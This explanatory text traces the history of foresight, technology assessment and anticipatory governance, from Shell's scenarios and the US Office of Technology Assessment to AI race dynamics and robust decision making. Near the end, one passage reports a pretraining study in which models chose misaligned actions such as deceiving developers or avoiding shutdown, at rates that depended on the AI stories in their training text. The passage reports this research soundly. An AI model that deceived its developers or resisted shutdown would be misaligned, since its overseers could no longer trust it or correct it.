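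A set of scenarios without probabilities is also very hard to refute, because it can include one in which oil prices rise and another in which they fall. In the Harvard Business Review (2013), the practitioners Angela Wilkinson and Roland Kupers answer, as Kahn might have, that Shell's scenarios were never really about predicting the future, and *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) likewise stresses preparation. That is a reasonable aim, but advocates then have to show that scenarios lead to better decisions, and the evidence for this is still thin. They also cannot claim correct predictions as proof of the method, though Shell's book celebrating forty years of scenarios (2013) has a chapter on its "1973 oil shock scenario success".

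Decision-makers often need at least a rough probability. Suppose that a sea wall costs £10 million and would prevent £100 million of damage in one scenario out of four, and none in the others. It is worth building if that scenario has more than a 10 per cent chance of happening. A council that refuses to discuss the odds will still either build the wall or not, and so will act as if the chance were above or below 10 per cent. Practitioners fear that if scenarios are given probabilities, managers will plan for the most likely one and ignore the rest, and climate researchers have had a similar argument about emission scenarios. One compromise is to ask only whether the chance is clearly above or below the level at which the decision would change. Wack himself wanted Shell's managers to see in 1972 that one family of scenarios was far more likely than the other, and the set became famous because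 he was right.

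## Technology assessment and foresight inside government, 1972 to 2026

In October 1972, a month after Shell's planners presented their oil scenarios, the US Congress created an Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to study the effects of new technology. Many of the experts who advised members of Congress on votes about rockets, reactors and pesticides worked for the departments requesting the money. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) quotes Senator Edward Bartlett, who complained in 1963 that committees relied on "the very scientists who will spend the money".

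### How the office worked and why it closed

The Office of Technology Assessment was founded by law to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, sat on the board that set the office's policy and appointed its director. Any committee chair, the board or the director could request a study. The staff then defined the question, hired outside specialists for parts of the work, and consulted a panel of experts and interest groups. The finished report described several options for Congress and their likely effects, without recommending one. In 23 years the office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, and its budget peaked at $21 million a year.

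A full study by the Office of Technology Assessment could take 18 months or more. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said that too many reports came out well after Congress had decided. But critics in the early years had complained of too many short analyses. The office was supposed to give early warnings about technology and also help committees with current bills, and a study that suited one purpose was often a poor fit for the other.

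Some Republicans also thought the office was biased. In 1984 it published a study by the physicist Ashton Carter that was very sceptical of President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused the office of trying to discredit the plan. The director asked three analysts to review the study, who advised against withdrawing it, but Heritage considered the reviewers unsympathetic to missile defence too. A finding that a president's favourite project will not work is bound to look partisan, even when it is right. The United States never built the shield Reagan had described, which suggests that Carter's doubts were reasonable.

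The Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994 and wanted to show that they would cut Congress's own spending first. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the bill that ended funding for the Office of Technology Assessment, admitted that the office had "done a good job" but said that other agencies did the same work. Congress also rejected a plan to keep a smaller version of the office inside the Congressional Research Service. The office closed on 29 September 1995.

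Later events make the charge that the OTA duplicated other agencies' work look weak. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, was one of the agencies that Packard expected to take over that work. It published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. The OTA's total was 750, and although that includes many short papers, the gap is still large. The GAO set up a bigger science and technology team in 2019. In 2025 a House committee proposed cutting the GAO's whole budget by almost half, but the final law left it unchanged. Congress never repealed the law that created the OTA, so it could reopen the office by funding it.

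### Collingridge's remedy

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was an attempt to find out early about harm from technology. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, doubted that anyone could do this reliably. His control dilemma is that by the time people know enough about the harm to act, "control has become costly and slow", because factories, jobs and habits have developed around the technology.

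Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) that most of Collingridge's work was about how to respond to the dilemma. Many writers who cite the dilemma leave this out. He advised governments to assume that they would make mistakes, and to choose technologies whose mistakes show up quickly and are cheap to correct. He called the expense of correcting a mistaken decision its control cost, which tends to be high when a technology takes years to build, comes in large units, ties up a lot of capital and needs its own infrastructure. He found these features in nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle.

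Electricity was one of his main cases. Like Amory Lovins, he thought that forecasts of growing demand were partly self-fulfilling. He said that planners fear blackouts more than idle power stations, so they forecast on the high side and build large stations. He called the result the hedging circle. The circle can break, as it did after the oil shock of 1973, when American demand grew much more slowly than utilities had forecast and they cancelled about a hundred reactors, some of them partly built.

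An invented example shows what Collingridge wanted planners to compare. Suppose that a utility expects to need 1,200 megawatts of new capacity in ten years. One large station would cost £1.2 billion. Twelve small ones would cost £110 million each, or £1.32 billion in all. If demand grows as forecast, the small stations cost £120 million more. If it grows only half as much, the utility can stop after seven of them, having started one too many, and spend £770 million. That saves £430 million compared with the large station. Ignoring running costs, the small stations are therefore the better choice if the chance of low demand is above:

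120 / (120 + 430) = 22 per cent

The remedy still requires some forecasting. The utility has to judge roughly how likely its forecast is to be wrong, which is easier than getting the forecast right.

Somebody also has to notice the mistake. Collingridge's example was Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the environment in the 1930s, whose work set a limit for safe exposure that was much too high. The company that sold lead additives for petrol paid Kehoe, and for decades few other scientists studied the question. The last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, Algeria, stopped in 2021, about a century after chemists discovered the additive. But lead does not fit the dilemma perfectly, because several American doctors warned about it in the 1920s, when the additive was still easy to ban, and the industry prevailed anyway.

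Correctability helps least when a harm is irreversible by the time people see it. A government can close a coal plant early, but it cannot easily remove the carbon dioxide the plant has already emitted. A company that publishes an AI model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't recall the copies. Genus and Stirling add that Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say in it, but never explained how to identify them or give them any real influence. Later planners developed his main idea into adaptive plans, which state in advance what would make the government change course.

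### From assessing technology to shaping it

In the 1980s Dutch researchers developed constructive technology assessment, which tries to influence a technology while engineers are still designing it. Schot and Rip, in *The past and future of constructive technology assessment* (1997), describe a shift from assessing the impacts of a finished product to broadening the design process. If a company were developing a sensor to monitor elderly people at home, for example, the OTA might have reported to Congress on its effects on privacy and hospital costs. A constructive assessment would bring nurses, patients and insurers together with the engineers, who might then decide that the sensor should not store video. The approach needs companies willing to listen. Genus and Stirling observe that in practice it has focused more on firms, regulators and researchers than on ordinary citizens.

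The American political scientist David Guston took the idea further in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2010), which defines anticipatory governance as a capacity, spread throughout society, to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". He thinks its three parts work only in combination. Foresight produces several plausible futures for people to discuss, engagement brings in the public, and integration has social scientists work alongside natural scientists and engineers.

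Guston could try this out because a 2003 law required American nanotechnology research, which deals with matter at the scale of molecules, to consider its effects on society. The centre he directed at Arizona State University received $6.2 million for 2005 to 2010. In 2008 it gathered citizens in six places across the country to deliberate on using nanotechnology to enhance human abilities. It also coordinated a project that trained ten doctoral students to work inside twenty laboratories and ask scientists about their choices as they made them. The centre wrote scenarios with a team building a device to detect disease from a drop of blood before symptoms appeared, and the team changed the focus of some of its research.

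Guston reports that the scientists became more aware of the social side of their work and that some changed their laboratory practice. These results are encouraging, but they come from the people who ran the programme and cover only what happened in laboratories, not whether any technology reached the public in a safer or fairer form. The budget also limited what the centre could anticipate. It received about half the money it had asked for, so it dropped its planned programmes on environmental health and safety and on equity.

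### When "if" becomes "when"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thought that much of the ethical debate about nanotechnology was a waste of effort. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) describes a common mistake in reasoning. A writer begins with something that might happen, such as machines that read thoughts, and then says that we must prepare for the resulting loss of privacy, as if the machines were on their way. In an extreme version, the writer begins by saying that withholding a cure for ageing might be murder, if such a cure existed, and ends by saying that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder.

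Nordmann objected that such arguments rely on credulity about the technology, and that people cannot make proper sense of questions about beings so unlike themselves. His most practical objection was that attention is scarce. *Mind the gap revisited* (Nordmann and Rip, 2009) gives the example of ethicists discussing mind-reading implants while mostly ignoring deep-brain stimulation, which doctors were already using to treat Parkinson's disease and which could alter a patient's mood or even personality.

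One reply is that a remote possibility can deserve attention if the harm would be very great and early preparation costs little. Governments prepare for pandemics on this basis. But almost any imagined catastrophe passes this test if nobody has to defend its probability, which is why Nordmann and Rip wanted more "reality checks" on the promises and fears about a technology.

Urueña (2022) offers a different defence in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*. He argues that Nordmann's objections apply to attempts to know what will happen, whereas anticipatory governance uses imagined futures to expose assumptions and make people less certain that technology has only one possible path. This is a fair description of what Guston intended, but it doesn't answer the point about scarce attention, because a workshop on mind-reading machines takes as much time whether or not the participants regard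 it as a prediction.

Nordmann's examples have fared unevenly since 2007. Nobody has conquered ageing or built the molecular factories that were supposed to bring global abundance. But in 2024 Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to data from people's nervous systems. He also listed the claim that criminal law would have to hold intelligent machines responsible for what they do. Legislators do have to decide who is liable when an AI system causes harm, though they are not making the machines themselves criminally responsible. Speculation about neural privacy and machine responsibility was therefore less idle than it looked, but it is hard to show that the early debates improved the later laws.

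Nordmann mentions a better way to respond to a conditional claim. When people hear that the Netherlands will be under water if present warming continues, they ask whether it will continue and whether anyone can stop it. People can investigate both questions now. An ethicist could similarly ask what would have to be invented before a machine could read thoughts, and how much of that already exists.

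### Four approaches in climate governance

Climate researchers borrowed the term anticipatory governance and used it for quite different activities. *Four approaches to anticipatory climate governance* (Muiderman, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) reviewed work from several fields and sorted it by its view of the future, the actions it implies now, and its ultimate aim. The last column of the table applies the paper's four approaches to an invented city facing rising seas.

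| Approach | View of the future | What it asks of a government | The coastal city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable futures | Experts can estimate risks, at least partly | Plan and invest to reduce them | Builds a sea wall to the height that the projections require |
| Plausible futures | Several futures could happen, and nobody can rank them | Prepare for all of them, with the public involved | Rehearses its response to three different sea levels with residents |
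| Pluralistic futures | Different groups imagine different worlds | Bring the groups together to create a new future | Lets fishing families and tenants help design a new waterfront or a move inland |
| Performative futures | Every claim about the future influences the present | Examine whose interests the claim serves | Asks who drew the flood map and whose homes it will make unsaleable |

The approaches can conflict. A city that spends money on a high wall has less for moving people inland, and it will probably allow more building behind the wall once it is built. The last approach is a useful check on the other three, but a mayor who has to decide within days cannot use it to choose what to do.

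Muiderman (2022), in *The Anticipatory Governance of Sustainable Futures*, then examined how people use these ideas in practice, in a worldwide network of food researchers and in climate planning in West Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia and Central America. Most practitioners mixed the approaches. They often described the future as deeply uncertain and invited people to imagine alternatives, but the resulting policies still read like technical plans based on prediction. Organisers tended to fit participants' visions into existing policy instead of letting them challenge it. Muiderman also found that much of the work relied on Western science and funding, and she worries that this pushes out other ideas of a good future.

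The finding is plausible, because a finance ministry needs a budget and a list of projects, and a vision of a different society provides neither. But the finding doesn't show that the more radical visions would have led to better policies. Muiderman studied how organisers handled the future, and it is too early to know how well the resulting plans will protect people from drought or floods.

### Giving the future a place in government

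Some countries have tried to solve the problem with permanent institutions, whose powers differ a great deal.

| Institution | Powers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Finland's Committee for the Future, since 1993 | Members of parliament answer a government report on the future once each term | Rarely handles bills |
| Hungary's ombudsman for future generations, 2008 to 2011 | Investigated complaints, obtained documents, joined court cases and could ask for harmful projects to be suspended | Parliament could abolish the office |
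| Wales's Well-being of Future Generations Act, 2015, and commissioner | Public bodies must consider the long term, and the commissioner reviews their work and makes recommendations | The commissioner cannot overrule them |
| Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, since 2009 | Advises senior officials from within the Prime Minister's Office | No legal powers and little public scrutiny |
| UN Declaration on Future Generations, 2024 | Governments promise to take future generations into account | Not legally binding |

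Finland's committee has 17 members from all the larger parties. In each parliamentary term the government must send parliament a report on a long-term question, and the committee drafts the reply. This obliges a prime minister to discuss the distant future in public at least once every four years. Finnish political scientists credit the committee with helping to build a foresight network across government, but they have found little direct influence on legislation. The committee may have survived for more than thirty years partly because it seldom obstructs anyone.

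The Hungarian ombudsman, the environmental lawyer Sándor Fülöp, had the power to intervene, and his office took up hundreds of citizens' complaints about matters such as pollution and building on green land. Under the constitution that took effect in 2012, Hungary merged its specialised ombudsmen into one office, and the guardian of future generations became a deputy with fewer powers of his own. He had no protection against the reorganisation, although the government did not single him out.

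Congress closed the OTA even though it had no power over anyone, so weakness does not guarantee that an institution will last. A new majority could remove either the OTA or the ombudsman for future generations at little political risk. In the ombudsman's case, the people it represented had not been born and could not vote against a government that abolished it.

Wales has the most ambitious law of the five. It sets seven national goals and requires ministers, councils and health boards to show how they have considered long-term needs, prevention and the views of the people affected. Its best-known test was a proposed motorway around Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion. A planning inspector recommended the road, while the commissioner, Sophie Howe, argued that it was incompatible with the Act. In 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled it because of its cost and the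 damage it would do to the environment. The Act gave opponents of the road a strong argument, but Drakeford had long been sceptical of it and money was short, so nobody can say whether the Act was decisive.

The courts have not given the Act much force. When parents tried to use it against the closure of a school, a High Court judge refused to hear the challenge and described the Act as deliberately vague and aspirational. The Auditor General for Wales, who must examine how public bodies apply it, reported in April 2025 that there were good examples but the Act was not producing the system-wide change it was meant to bring about. Short-term budgets are one obvious reason, because a health board funded one year at a time will find it hard to pay for prevention that takes fifteen years to save money.

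Government foresight in Singapore relies on access to senior officials instead of law. Officials began using scenarios in the Ministry of Defence in the 1980s and learned much from Shell. The present centre is small, but it works closely with the civil servants who run the ministries and can raise awkward possibilities with them directly. The same party has governed since 1959, so officials can expect to deal with the consequences of their plans. Nearly everything known about the centre's influence comes from people who have worked there, and there is no independent evaluation comparable to the one in Wales. The model would be hard to copy in a country where the government changes every few years.

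The UN declaration is too recent to judge. Governments adopted it in September 2024 and agreed to review their progress at a General Assembly meeting in the 2028–29 session. In December 2024 the European Union gained its first commissioner responsible for fairness between generations, but neither the post nor the declaration gives anyone the power to stop a decision.

### Future-proof rules for AI

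The European Union wanted its AI Act to last. Lawmakers can help a law last by regulating what a technology does without naming a particular technical design, or by letting officials update the details. For *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues asked 29 European specialists in AI policy in 2024 how well these approaches were likely to work. They used a Policy Delphi, a version of RAND's Delphi method that tries to bring out disagreements instead of reducing them.

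The specialists thought that the policies they most wanted, such as giving citizens a larger part in decisions about AI, were among the less likely to happen. The experts on RAND's 1964 automation panel, by contrast, tended to expect the measures they liked. The difference may simply reflect the newer panel's greater experience of EU policymaking. The newer panel was also small and self-selected from the 203 people the researchers invited, and it included hardly anyone from industry.

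The panel broadly agreed that how long an AI law lasts would depend more on enforcement than on its scope or technical wording. This fits the Welsh case, where the law already calls for public bodies to think ahead and the difficulty is getting them to do so. In November 2025, little more than a year after the AI Act came into force, the European Commission proposed loosening parts of the EU's digital rules in its Digital Omnibus package. Ojanen and colleagues link the proposal to growing geopolitical competition. Flexible drafting can keep a law up to date with technology, but it also makes the law easier for a later government to weaken.

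In *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI*, Zable and Verhulst (2026) brought together 19 practitioners to look for early signs of changes that get around a rule without anyone breaking it. In one example, from Taiwan, the government kept the timing of its traffic lights on a protected network, but a navigation app worked out the timing from the movements of its users' cars and showed drivers an accurate countdown to the green light. A rule about who may release government data doesn't stop a company from inferring the same information from another source.

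Foresight units now also use AI in their own work. The World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), written with the OECD, draws on the views of 167 foresight experts in 55 countries. The experts valued AI mainly for saving time on repetitive tasks. Many distrusted what it wrote, partly because they thought it relied too much on existing knowledge to imagine a different future. AI systems have improved quickly since then, so that opinion may be out of date.

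## Critical futures studies and how forecasts shape events, 1979 to 2026

Most government foresight units ask what may happen and how to prepare for it. From the late 1970s some futurists instead studied images of the future, asking where they come from, who gains from them and how they affect events. Kristóf dates the growth of this critical approach to the 1980s and 1990s. Flechtheim and Jungk had already accused forecasters of serving the powerful, and their successors tried to turn this criticism into methods.

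### Dator's four futures

Jim Dator, a political scientist at the University of Hawaii, at first assumed that good data and models would reveal one true future. But he kept finding forecasts that contradicted one another and still made sense on their own premises. In *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School*, Dator (2009) recalls collecting images of the future from company plans, laws, opinion polls, science fiction and the speculative last chapters of books. He found that almost all fell into four groups. Dator had used these four groups for three decades by 2009, according to *Jim Dator's Alternative Futures and the Path to IAF's Aspirational Futures* (Bezold, 2009).

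In "continued growth", the economy keeps expanding, as nearly every government officially expects. In "collapse", society breaks down or falls back to a simpler state, whatever the cause. In "discipline", people limit growth and organise life around some other value, such as religion or love of the land. In "transformation", technology changes humanity itself. For AI, these might mean, respectively, a profitable new tool, a disaster, strict limits on what machines may do, and a world in which machines do nearly all the work.

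Dator wanted every exercise to include at least one future of each type, rather than high, medium and low versions of one forecast, because each type rests on a different theory of how the world works. He also held that none of the four is a best or worst case, and that all are equally likely in the long run.

Dator's set is a useful checklist of stories, since most groups will otherwise assume that present trends continue. It is not quite complete, because it leaves out the belief that nothing will change and the belief that the future is in God's hands. The equal probabilities have no basis. If Dator had split collapse into extinction and decline, the same reasoning would have given each of the five categories a fifth instead of a quarter.

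In Dator's exercise, participants learn about only one future and must treat it as their real life. In groups of up to ten, they discuss what people would do there and which of today's problems would be gone. They then judge how likely and how desirable that future is, and list five things to do now to bring about its good parts and five to prevent its bad ones. They describe the future they want only later. In August 2006, Dator's colleagues decorated four large rooms as versions of Hawaii in 2050, and more than 500 residents each spent 45 minutes in two of them. Practitioners of the method must give equal time to futures that the client would rather avoid. For most of Dator's career, that meant collapse.

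*Imagining Our AI Future to Inform Today's Policy Discussions* (Lee, 2025) describes a workshop at Georgetown University that adapted the four futures to AI. Participants considered, for example, how AI-generated images might affect society up to 2049. They then drafted policies, such as a ban on faked images in political advertising, and chose dates for them to take effect. But Lee's four paths were growth, collapse, continuation and transformation. They leave out discipline, the future in which a society decides to limit a technology it could build, which is a real loss in a workshop on AI policy.

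### Causal layered analysis

Sohail Inayatullah, a political scientist who trained in Hawaii, wanted to examine the assumptions beneath a problem before anyone wrote scenarios about it. *Causal Layered Analysis* (Inayatullah, 1998) distinguishes four layers of a problem, each of which suggests a different solution. The top layer, the litany, consists of widely repeated headlines and figures. Below it are social causes, then the worldview that makes those causes seem natural, and finally a myth or metaphor that gives the worldview its emotional force.

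At a workshop in Thailand in 1993, participants applied the method to Bangkok's traffic. At the level of the litany, the answer was to hire transport consultants. At the level of social causes, it was to build more roads. At the level of worldview, Thailand had adopted a model of growth that concentrated wealth in the capital and treated rural people as backward, so the answer was to spread economic activity around the country. At the level of myth, participants wanted a new idea of being Thai that valued local self-reliance.

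The same steps can be applied to the question of why people so often describe AI governance as a race:

| Layer | Explanation | Response it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Litany | News reports rank countries and companies by their latest models and chips | Spend more and release sooner |
| Social causes | Investors reward whoever is first, and governments cannot see what their rivals are training | Inspections and shared safety standards |
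| Worldview | States must dominate or submit, and technology advances along a single track | Ask which AI abilities a country needs and which it could do without |
| Myth | The race to the Moon or the atomic bomb, with a finish line and one winner | Try another image, such as civil aviation, where a crash anywhere worries passengers everywhere |

"Race" is a fair description if the first country to build powerful AI could stop everyone else from catching up, but arriving a year early may matter little if the technology spreads as electricity did. Causal layered analysis can't settle this, but a group can use it to see that it needs evidence on how long a lead would last and what the leading country could do with it. The group then has to return to the upper layers and design a policy. Inayatullah warns that people can spend so long questioning a problem that they never design one.

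His least satisfying case was a meeting of university managers about cuts in government funding. They could hardly question the prevailing view of money because their jobs depended on it. Staff at AI companies might find it just as hard to question the AI race. Language is another obstacle. *Myth in CLA* proposes two Chinese terms for the lowest layer, "core belief" and "heroic myth", because the word "myth" fits the Chinese context poorly. American and Chinese officials discussing the race would have this difficulty with the layer that the method's users value most.

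### Sardar and the colonised future

Ziauddin Sardar, a British writer born in Pakistan, argued in *Colonising the future* (1993) that futures studies was becoming a tool for controlling the futures of non-Western societies, as he thought development studies had controlled their present. He cited the field's reference works as evidence. The four bibliographies in a new UNESCO guide had only one entry by a non-Western writer in total. A textbook by the president of the World Future Society presented eleven masters of the field, all of them white and only one a woman. Another book surveyed the beliefs of 17 leading futurists, all white men, chosen by its writers and ten corporate subscribers.

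Sardar thought such lists perpetuate themselves because teachers assign the writers they find in bibliographies, other scholars cite those writers, and governments in poorer countries eventually hire them as consultants. He also criticized Western futurists who looked beyond the West, accusing the physicist Fritjof Capra of taking Indian metaphysics out of context to rescue Western science.

His evidence shows convincingly whom the field ignored, but not that the neglect shaped national plans. He asserts that an American government report set the priorities of Malaysia's Vision 2020 and similar plans, but doesn't compare the documents. He also attributes the Office of Technology Assessment partly to the energy scare and the Iranian revolution, although Congress created it in 1972, before the oil embargo. Critics could complain that he condemns Western futurists both for ignoring other cultures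 and for borrowing from them. Futurists could avoid both criticisms by citing and employing thinkers from those cultures and letting them choose the questions.

For a practitioner, this means involving people before anyone has picked the driving forces, instead of asking them to comment on finished scenarios. A country that buys all its AI from abroad might care less about who wins an AI race than about who owns its citizens' data, or whether the systems work in its languages. Sardar's later book *Rescuing All Our Futures* (1998) described the future as "the last frontier where non-western societies are still free". Phar (2026), in *Why the world must take futures studies seriously*, presents his recent work with Mirza Sarajkić as a call for indigenous foresight that can resist "digital colonialism".

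### Futures literacy

Riel Miller, an economist who led foresight work at UNESCO, thought people needed to learn how they use the future before trying to improve their picture of it. He called this skill futures literacy. Someone who has it can identify the assumptions behind an imagined future, change them and notice new things in the present. From 2012 his project ran more than thirty "laboratories" around the world to teach and study the skill.

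A futures literacy laboratory usually begins by asking participants what they expect. In *Annex 2.4 Futures Literacy Lab 3h Example* (2023), they close their eyes, imagine waking up in 2070 and describe a working day in a future they think is likely. Later the organisers introduce an unfamiliar future that contradicts their assumptions, and ask what new questions it raises about the present. In Sierra Leone in 2014, a group discussing how young people become adults realised that it had assumed a single path of "growing up". It then considered other ways people might take on responsibility in a country recovering from civil war.

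Practitioners of futures literacy judge an exercise by the new questions people ask about the present rather than by the quality of the scenarios. Futures literacy laboratories teach people to talk about their assumptions and then count that talk as evidence of the skill, so Miller's comparison of them to particle accelerators that reveal something invisible is too generous. Gutarra Romero has proposed a standard assessment covering six dimensions of futures literacy, which would at least let researchers measure people's skill before they are taught.

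### Expectations and imaginaries

All these methods assume that images of the future influence events, an effect called reflexivity. Sociologists of expectations study how this happens with new technologies. In 1993 the Dutch researcher Harro van Lente described how a promise becomes a requirement. Engineers announce that a device is possible, and funders pay them to develop it. Rivals join in for fear of missing out. Soon the engineers have to deliver what they had called possible. Promises can also excuse inaction, as critics say of climate pathways that rely on later removing carbon dioxide from the air.

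Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who study the politics of science, examined longer-lasting visions held by whole nations. In 2009 they introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginaries" for shared visions of social life that a country's technological projects reflect and help bring about. They compared nuclear power in the United States, where the state presented itself as containing a dangerous technology, with nuclear power in South Korea, where the state presented it as a means of national development. These visions helped explain why the two countries argued about different risks.

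Material interests could explain part of the contrast, since South Korea has very little fuel of its own. The case for an imaginary as a cause is strongest when countries with similar interests choose differently, or when a policy continues after the interest that first justified it has gone. Researchers comparing national AI strategies face the same problem. A government may talk of catching up because it holds that vision, or because its companies are behind.

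### Moore's law

The standard example of a forecast that became a target is Moore's Law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year for ten years. In 1975 he revised the rate to every two years. The Computer History Museum's *1965* explains that his newer data included more microprocessors, which were less dense than memory chips. Intel's *Moore's Law* (2023) acknowledges that the observation became a goal for the company and its competitors.

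Each generation of chips needs new machines, materials and designs from many firms, which have to start work years in advance. With a shared forecast, they could plan what to have ready and when. *Extending Moore's Law* describes the industry's 2003 roadmap as a plan for sustaining Moore's Law. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* adds that companies kept up the pace because they feared falling behind, so competition might have produced much of the progress without Moore's prediction.

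Moore's forecast needed favorable physics as well as belief to come true. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* recounts how the engineer Carver Mead promoted Moore's graphs to companies and the military, and showed that transistors worked better as they shrank. Many governments of the 1950s believed just as firmly in very cheap nuclear power and spent heavily on it, but they didn't get it.

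Mollick (2006) doubts that the record of Moore's law deserves its reputation. One reason for caution is that people quote several versions of the law, so anyone who chooses a version afterwards can usually find one that roughly fits. Over ten years, doubling every year multiplies the number of transistors by 1,024, doubling every 18 months by about 100, and doubling every two years by 32.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

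A self-fulfilling forecast makes its outcome more likely, and a self-defeating one makes it less likely. The AI race could be self-fulfilling. Suppose that two governments can each be cautious or race. Both get 4 points if both are cautious and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A government that thinks its rival will race with probability p can expect:

caution: 4(1 − p)

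racing: 3(1 − p) + 2p = 3 − p

Racing is better when p is above one third. If a trusted forecaster announces that both will race, or that both will be cautious, both will act as forecast. Either forecast would be right, so accuracy gives the forecaster no reason to prefer one. But if racing alone earned 5 points instead of 3, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and different language would not change what either side did. Much of the disagreement about AI race rhetoric is about which of these games governments are playing.

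Warnings are often meant to be self-defeating. After chemists warned in 1974 that certain industrial gases would destroy the ozone layer, governments restricted them and averted the worst damage. Inayatullah counts *The Limits to Growth* among the warnings whose predictions people can avert by believing them. That defence needs evidence that people responded enough to change the outcome. Governments never stopped the growth of population and capital, so the warning cannot explain why the model's dates were wrong.

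Predictions may also fulfil themselves through AI, because language models learn from text that includes stories and forecasts about dangerous AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a model on text that differed only in its content about AI. They gave the models thousands of situations with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving developers or avoiding shutdown. One of these situations was based on the scenario AI 2027. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action before any safety training.

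| Training text | Questions matched by the added stories | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added stories made up about 1 per cent of the text. Those about misbehaviour had a small effect on the questions they matched and none on the others. After later training in helpfulness and safety, the model trained on them did better than the ordinary one. Removing discussion of AI helped more, which suggests that ordinary writing about AI does some harm. The benefit of the good examples was much larger and lasted through the later training. These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, so the results may not carry over to powerful systems acting on their own. As they stand, the results support adding good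 examples to the training text more than silencing people who warn about AI.

### Can anyone test these methods?

Fergnani and Chermack (2021) argue in *The resistance to scientific theory in futures and foresight* that the field's own norms have kept it out of mainstream social science by discouraging theories that researchers could test and improve. The objection applies strongly to critical methods, because later events can't show that a workshop failed if it produced no forecast.

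Minkkinen (2021), in *Rigor and diversity in the futures field*, welcomes the demand for rigour but suggests learning from history and the social study of science as well as from management research. Derbyshire (2022), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, sees a pressing need for evidence that foresight tools work, but also notes that experiments shut out the outside influences that make the future uncertain. However, these methods make claims about people that researchers can test now. For example, researchers can test whether causal layered analysis widens the range of policies that a group considers by counting the policies.

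*Futures participation as anticipatory practice* (Armanto, 2024) describes two one-day workshops in Finland on farming and climate change, modelled on Jungk's. Before the workshops and two weeks after, 26 participants answered questions on topics such as their openness to alternatives and their belief that they could influence the future. Their overall scores did not change. In later interviews, six farmers said that the workshops had widened their perspectives and that meeting others with the same concerns had encouraged them.

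The survey is weak evidence against workshops, because it was small and 25 of the 26 respondents said beforehand that they thought about the future. The interviews are weak evidence in favour, because they covered only farmers who had also answered a follow-up survey. Lee's account of the Georgetown workshops reports a shift in participants' perspectives but gives no measurement of it. Organisers could test workshops by randomly assigning officials to a session or an ordinary briefing on the same subject, then asking judges who don't know which officials attended which to compare the officials' draft policies. To test Sardar's complaint, they need only check who chose the questions and whose proposals reached the final document.

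## Planning without agreed probabilities, 1990s to 2026

Officials who have considered a wider range of futures in a workshop still have to choose a policy, and they may disagree about how likely each future is. In the 1990s a group at RAND began to develop a way of choosing that does not require them to agree on the odds. The method grew out of an argument about combat simulations. In April 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to retake the Falkland Islands from Argentina, RAND analysts who distrusted the simulations challenged colleagues who favoured them to predict the war. Everyone knew roughly what forces Britain and Argentina had. The colleagues declined, saying that the models were meant to give insight. The sceptics wondered what that insight was worth if nobody trusted the models' predictions.

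In 1993, Steven Bankes of RAND argued that a few models, such as an engineer's model of an aircraft, are accurate enough to stand in for the real thing, but that most models of society are collections of guesses. He proposed running these models thousands of times with different guesses to find out which conclusions hold across the runs. With Robert Lempert and Steven Popper, he developed this idea into robust decision making, which looks for a policy that would do acceptably well in many futures instead of trying to determine which future is likely.

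Lempert and colleagues illustrate the reasoning with an example from 1893, when the American Press Association asked 74 commentators to describe life in the 1990s. One expected businesses to communicate by electric transmissions, and another expected three hours to count as a long day's work. Nobody in 1893 could have known which forecast to believe, but a planner could have looked for a policy that made sense either way.

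### How robust decision making works

Analysts and decision-makers first list the possible policies, the uncertain quantities and the measures of success, and choose a model that connects them. In 2000, for example, David Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology, both, and neither. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs, such as the future cost of solar power and how quickly news of a good technology spreads among potential users.

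The computer then runs each policy in many futures. Robalino and Lempert searched for futures that differed as much as possible and ended up with 1,611. All of them reproduced the history of 1950 to 2000, yet their emissions in the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. As with the world models of the 1970s, a good fit to the past was little help in predicting what came next.

For every run, the analysts calculate the policy's regret:

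regret = best result attainable in that future − result of the chosen policy

A policy has zero regret in a future if people with perfect foresight would have chosen it. Measuring regret avoids marking a policy down for poor results in a future where every alternative would also have done badly. Lempert and colleagues sometimes divide regret by the best attainable result, because falling $100 short matters more when the best policy earns $200 than when it earns $1 million.

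In the next step, scenario discovery, analysts search the runs for the few conditions under which a policy fails. Suppose a flood policy fails in 200 of 1,000 runs. A program might find that 180 runs combine a fast rise in sea level with a building delay of more than five years, and that the policy fails in 150 of those. These two conditions account for 75 per cent of the failures (150 of 200), and the policy fails in 83 per cent of the runs that meet them (150 of 180). Adding a third condition could raise the second figure, but it would probably lower the first, and officials would find the result harder to remember. Analysts using scenario discovery identify the critical uncertainties by testing a particular policy, whereas a team using the two-axis method picks its two before testing anything.

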